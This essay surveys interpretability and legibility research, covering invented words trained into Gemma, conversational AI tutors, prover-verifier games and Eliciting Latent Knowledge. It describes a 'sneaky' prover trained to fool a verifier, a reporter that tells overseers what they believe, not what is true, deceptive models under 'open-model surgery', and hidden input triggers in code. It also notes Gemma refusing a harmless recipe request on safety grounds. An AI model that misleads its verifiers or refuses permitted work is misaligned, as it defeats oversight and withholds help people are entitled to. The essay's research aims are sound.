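Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words like these for machine concepts because familiar words invite mistakes. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language network that roughly tracked whether a text was favourable. They called it the "sentiment neuron", which encourages people to assume that the unit tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment.

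A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open Google model, and used it in prompts. They then adjusted only the new embedding until the model favoured one set of answers over another. Because nothing else in the model changed, it behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

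To capture Gemma's own standard for a good answer, the researchers had it write and score several answers to each request, then trained the word on the best and worst. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers from prompts that asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, and 3.2 to answers from prompts that asked for the opposite. The difference is small, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4. One prompt for a good tiramisu recipe produced a lavish one, while the prompt for a bad recipe produced a refusal on safety grounds. The researchers saw that refusals were often the answers Gemma scored lowest.

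In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and single-sentence answers, and tested whether Gemma could define them with synonyms and descriptions. To check a definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples. On average, the trained words closed 92% of that gap. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

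One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model. No English speaker would guess this meaning, and Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Longer definitions can also mislead people, even when they work well on the model. For a word trained on wrong answers, one description asked for brief, unhelpful replies, often a random word or string of characters, and never mentioned that the answers should be wrong. The descriptions for this concept still made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training examples.

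The closest example to an unfamiliar concept was a word for answers that Gemini, a stronger model than Gemma, would consider more probable than a reference answer. Nobody could write down a rule for identifying such answers. Gemma produced them 67% of the time when the prompt contained the trained word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. This shows that a model can learn a word for a concept that is hard to define, but the experiment didn't test whether people could learn it.

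In explicit code, helper names already work as new words, and the code defines each one completely. This allows a stricter test of a description. A programmer who has read only the description could write the helper from scratch, swap it into the program and rerun the program on the same inputs. Any difference in the output would reveal an error, as the list −3, −1 does for the helper wrongly named "maximum". But some ideas, such as rotation in the cosine program, have no separate piece of code to name.

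### A tutor that adapts to the reader

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems should explain themselves to people in conversation, keeping track of what each learner knows and finds confusing. It draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with help. A chess tutor built on AlphaZero might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then set puzzles to match.

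Kim and colleagues propose this but report no measurements. The nearest evidence is Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which programmers who asked an AI assistant about concepts tended to do well on a quiz, though they might have done well anyway.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and that the method suits cooperative models better than ones that might deceive. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that each explanation depends on the path the conversation took, so it is hard to reproduce, and that a model's fluent reasons may not reflect the computation that produced its output. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners to make early tests cheaper. The results would need checking against people, because explanations can be rated highly without being helpful, as happened with the logic programs.

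They also describe a safeguard they call "open-model surgery", in which researchers would alter a network's internals during the conversation and ask the model to explain the effect. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see.

This would work better with explicit code. A reader could propose a change to one line, ask the tutor to predict the result, and then run the program. Readers who have different conversations with the tutor will still get the same result from the same change, as long as any random numbers the program uses are the same. But running the code doesn't protect a reader from omissions, because a tutor could answer every question correctly and never mention the most important part of the program.

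### Training a system to write for weaker readers

Developers can reward a system for producing work that others can check, instead of adding a tutor afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first rewarded a model, the "prover", only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually unintelligible. Human reviewers had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

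The researchers then added a verifier, a much smaller model that learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, with correct ones rewarded in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Each new verifier trained on examples of both, so earlier ways of fooling it stopped working. After several rounds, reviewers could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

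The reviewers only had to decide whether a solution was right. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately separate this from explaining how a model reached its answer, so their "legibility" is narrower than being able to predict what a system will do. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training computation worked well, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. The researchers suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, although better settings might have helped. No one knows where human readers would fall on that scale.

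In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) largely avoided the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9%. A model trained in much the older way got 22.3%. However, Kim and Lee counted a rewrite as faithful if its final answer matched the solver's, so the rewrite might give an entirely different argument from the one that produced the answer. Hansen's team found this problem with the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes. Kim and Lee also ran no tests on people.

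Without such training, the reasoning of more accurate models may be less useful to weaker readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, took about 84,000 chains of reasoning from 12 open models, cut them off at various points, and gave them to weaker models to finish. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked eleventh for usefulness. Accurate models can still write useful reasoning, since Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first. The study had no human readers.

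Rewrites of explicit code can meet a higher standard than a matching final answer, because programmers can run the original and the rewrite on the same inputs and can sometimes prove that they always agree. If the readable version is fast enough, engineers can run it instead of the original, so that people read the same code the machine executes. The legibility tax would then be lost speed instead of wrong answers. But even the clearest rewrite may depend on an idea the reader lacks.

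### Building from readable parts

Thane Ruthenis, who studies the theory of agents, hopes to make such rewriting unnecessary. In September 2025 he began a series of posts, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, with a post titled *Research Agenda*. A world-model is the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. Ruthenis wants to build one that is separate from any agent with its own goals and made of parts people can read, instead of training a network and trying to decode it later.

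In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis writes that he more or less knows how to learn abstractions once someone has chosen the variables to describe, and how to handle structures that change over time. At that point he had done little work on choosing the variables, which he calls dataset assembly. That choice matters a lot because dividing the observations differently can lead to a different concept, as in the three-bit example.

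Ruthenis's plan has not yet produced a testable system. Reaching the size that Byrnes expected of a general model of the world would probably require a major advance in program induction, the automatic construction of programs from data. If the plan worked, readers could take out any part of the model, run it alone and compare it with what it is supposed to represent. However, as in library learning, making the parts explicit would not ensure that they matched concepts people already have.

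### When a false explanation looks true

A reader may like an explanation but have no way to tell whether it is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a version of this problem. A network predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner uses those predictions to choose actions. In the standard example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. The planner might choose actions that let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look fine, but the network's internal state might well reflect the theft, because that would help it predict the footage.

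People would therefore like a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter translates the information about the diamond in the predictor's state. Another works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that answer. The two agree whenever the person is right, so if the trainers label 10,000 cases correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that such training does not favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes. If the trainers label a few cases wrongly, the reporter that imitates them will score higher, because it will make the same mistakes.

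Trainers could try to catch the imitator by testing it on cases where they know more than the footage shows, perhaps from a hidden sensor. But a reporter could learn to imitate a better-informed person instead. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions, includes the idea of preferring a reporter that is useless for predicting people's beliefs. Researchers could train another network to predict human answers from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter when that network succeeds. But a truthful reporter also has to know how people use words, so its activations might reveal a good deal about their beliefs too.

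*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) used probes to look for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when its output is false. Researchers can test these probes on questions they can answer themselves, but success there doesn't guarantee that they will work on questions no person can answer.

An AI system that explains a program might describe what the code does, or what a reviewer would expect such code to do. For most programs and most inputs, the two descriptions are the same. When reviewers are wrong about the code, training the system on their ratings would reward it for describing what they expect.

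Many of these errors are easy to expose in explicit code, because anyone can check a claim about what the program returns by running it. Claims about the world are still hard to check. A reader could look up the value of a variable called `diamond_present` at any moment, but that variable might track only what the camera shows.

### The prediction test

Readers who understand a program should be able to predict what it will do, so asking them for predictions is one way to check an explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether a person who has learned a machine's concept can predict how the concept applies to new examples. A fuller test would also ask about unusual inputs and edits to the code, such as "If somebody deletes line 40, what will the program return?"

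The testers would write the final explanation before choosing the test cases, so that nobody could tailor it to those cases. They would run the program to get the correct answers, then ask readers to study the code and predict the results for half of the cases without running it. They would then randomly assign readers to receive either the explanation or an equally long but irrelevant text, such as an accurate description of a different program. All readers would then predict the results for the remaining cases.

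effect = improvement with the explanation − improvement with the irrelevant text

The control group matters because people may improve through practice or extra study time alone, and the grandmaster study lacked one. A negative effect would mean the explanation did harm, as with the noughts-and-crosses explanations.

In an invented example, a rule in a long program pauses a training run if the latest error is more than twice the median, or middle value, of the previous five. One explanation describes the rule correctly, and another wrongly says that it uses the average of the five. Of 60 programmers, 20 read the correct explanation, 20 read the wrong one, and 20 read an irrelevant text. Each programmer predicts whether the run will pause in 10 cases of each kind before reading and 10 more afterwards.

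Suppose a program pauses a run when the next error is more than twice the median of the previous five, and a false explanation says it uses the average instead. If the previous errors are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, the median and the average are both 1.0, so both explanations lead to the same predictions. If the previous errors are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, the median is 1 and the average is 4. An error of 3 then pauses the run, but a reader who believes the false explanation expects it to continue until the error passes 8. Editing the program can also show the difference between the two explanations. If somebody adds a line that multiplies the largest of the five errors by 10, five errors of 1 have a median of 1 but an average of 2.8. An error of 3 still pauses the run, while the false explanation puts the limit at 5.6.

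The invented results show the percentage of correct predictions before and after reading:

| Text | Ordinary inputs | Unusual inputs | Edited program |
|---|---|---|---|
| True explanation | 60 → 85 | 50 → 80 | 50 → 75 |
| False explanation | 60 → 85 | 50 → 30 | 50 → 30 |
| Irrelevant text | 60 → 65 | 50 → 55 | 50 → 55 |

On ordinary inputs, both explanations have an effect of 25 − 5 = 20 points, so a test that used only those inputs would rate them equally. On unusual inputs, the true explanation has an effect of 25 points and the false one −25. After the edit, the true explanation's effect is 20 points and the false one's is still −25. Each percentage comes from 200 answers, so the standard error of an effect would be at most about 7 points if the answers were independent. But each reader answers many questions, so the answers wouldn't be independent, and a real study would need more people.

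To design this test, somebody has to think of inputs on which the median and the average differ. With explicit code, a computer can often find them. A programmer writes the explanation as a small program, and the computer runs it and the original rule on many inputs to find where their outputs differ. This could expose the false explanation before anyone learns it. This method doesn't work for vague explanations, such as "this part keeps training stable", and it can't show whether people have understood a true explanation, so the test with readers is still necessary.

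Researchers can also rerun and edit trained networks exactly, but a change to one weight means little to a reader. Nanda's group could make a meaningful edit to its modular-addition network only after finding the five speeds. A programmer can describe an edit to a line of code immediately and test the part of the program that contains it separately.

Random tests can still miss rare behaviour. If a program does something different for one input in a billion, a million random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of including one that triggers it. A reader of explicit code might find the line responsible. But if that line compares a scrambled version of the input with a stored number, the reader could see that a trigger exists and delete it without being able to work out which input it is. In the invented example, even a reader who predicted every case correctly would not know whether the error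 that the rule monitors measures anything its developers care about.
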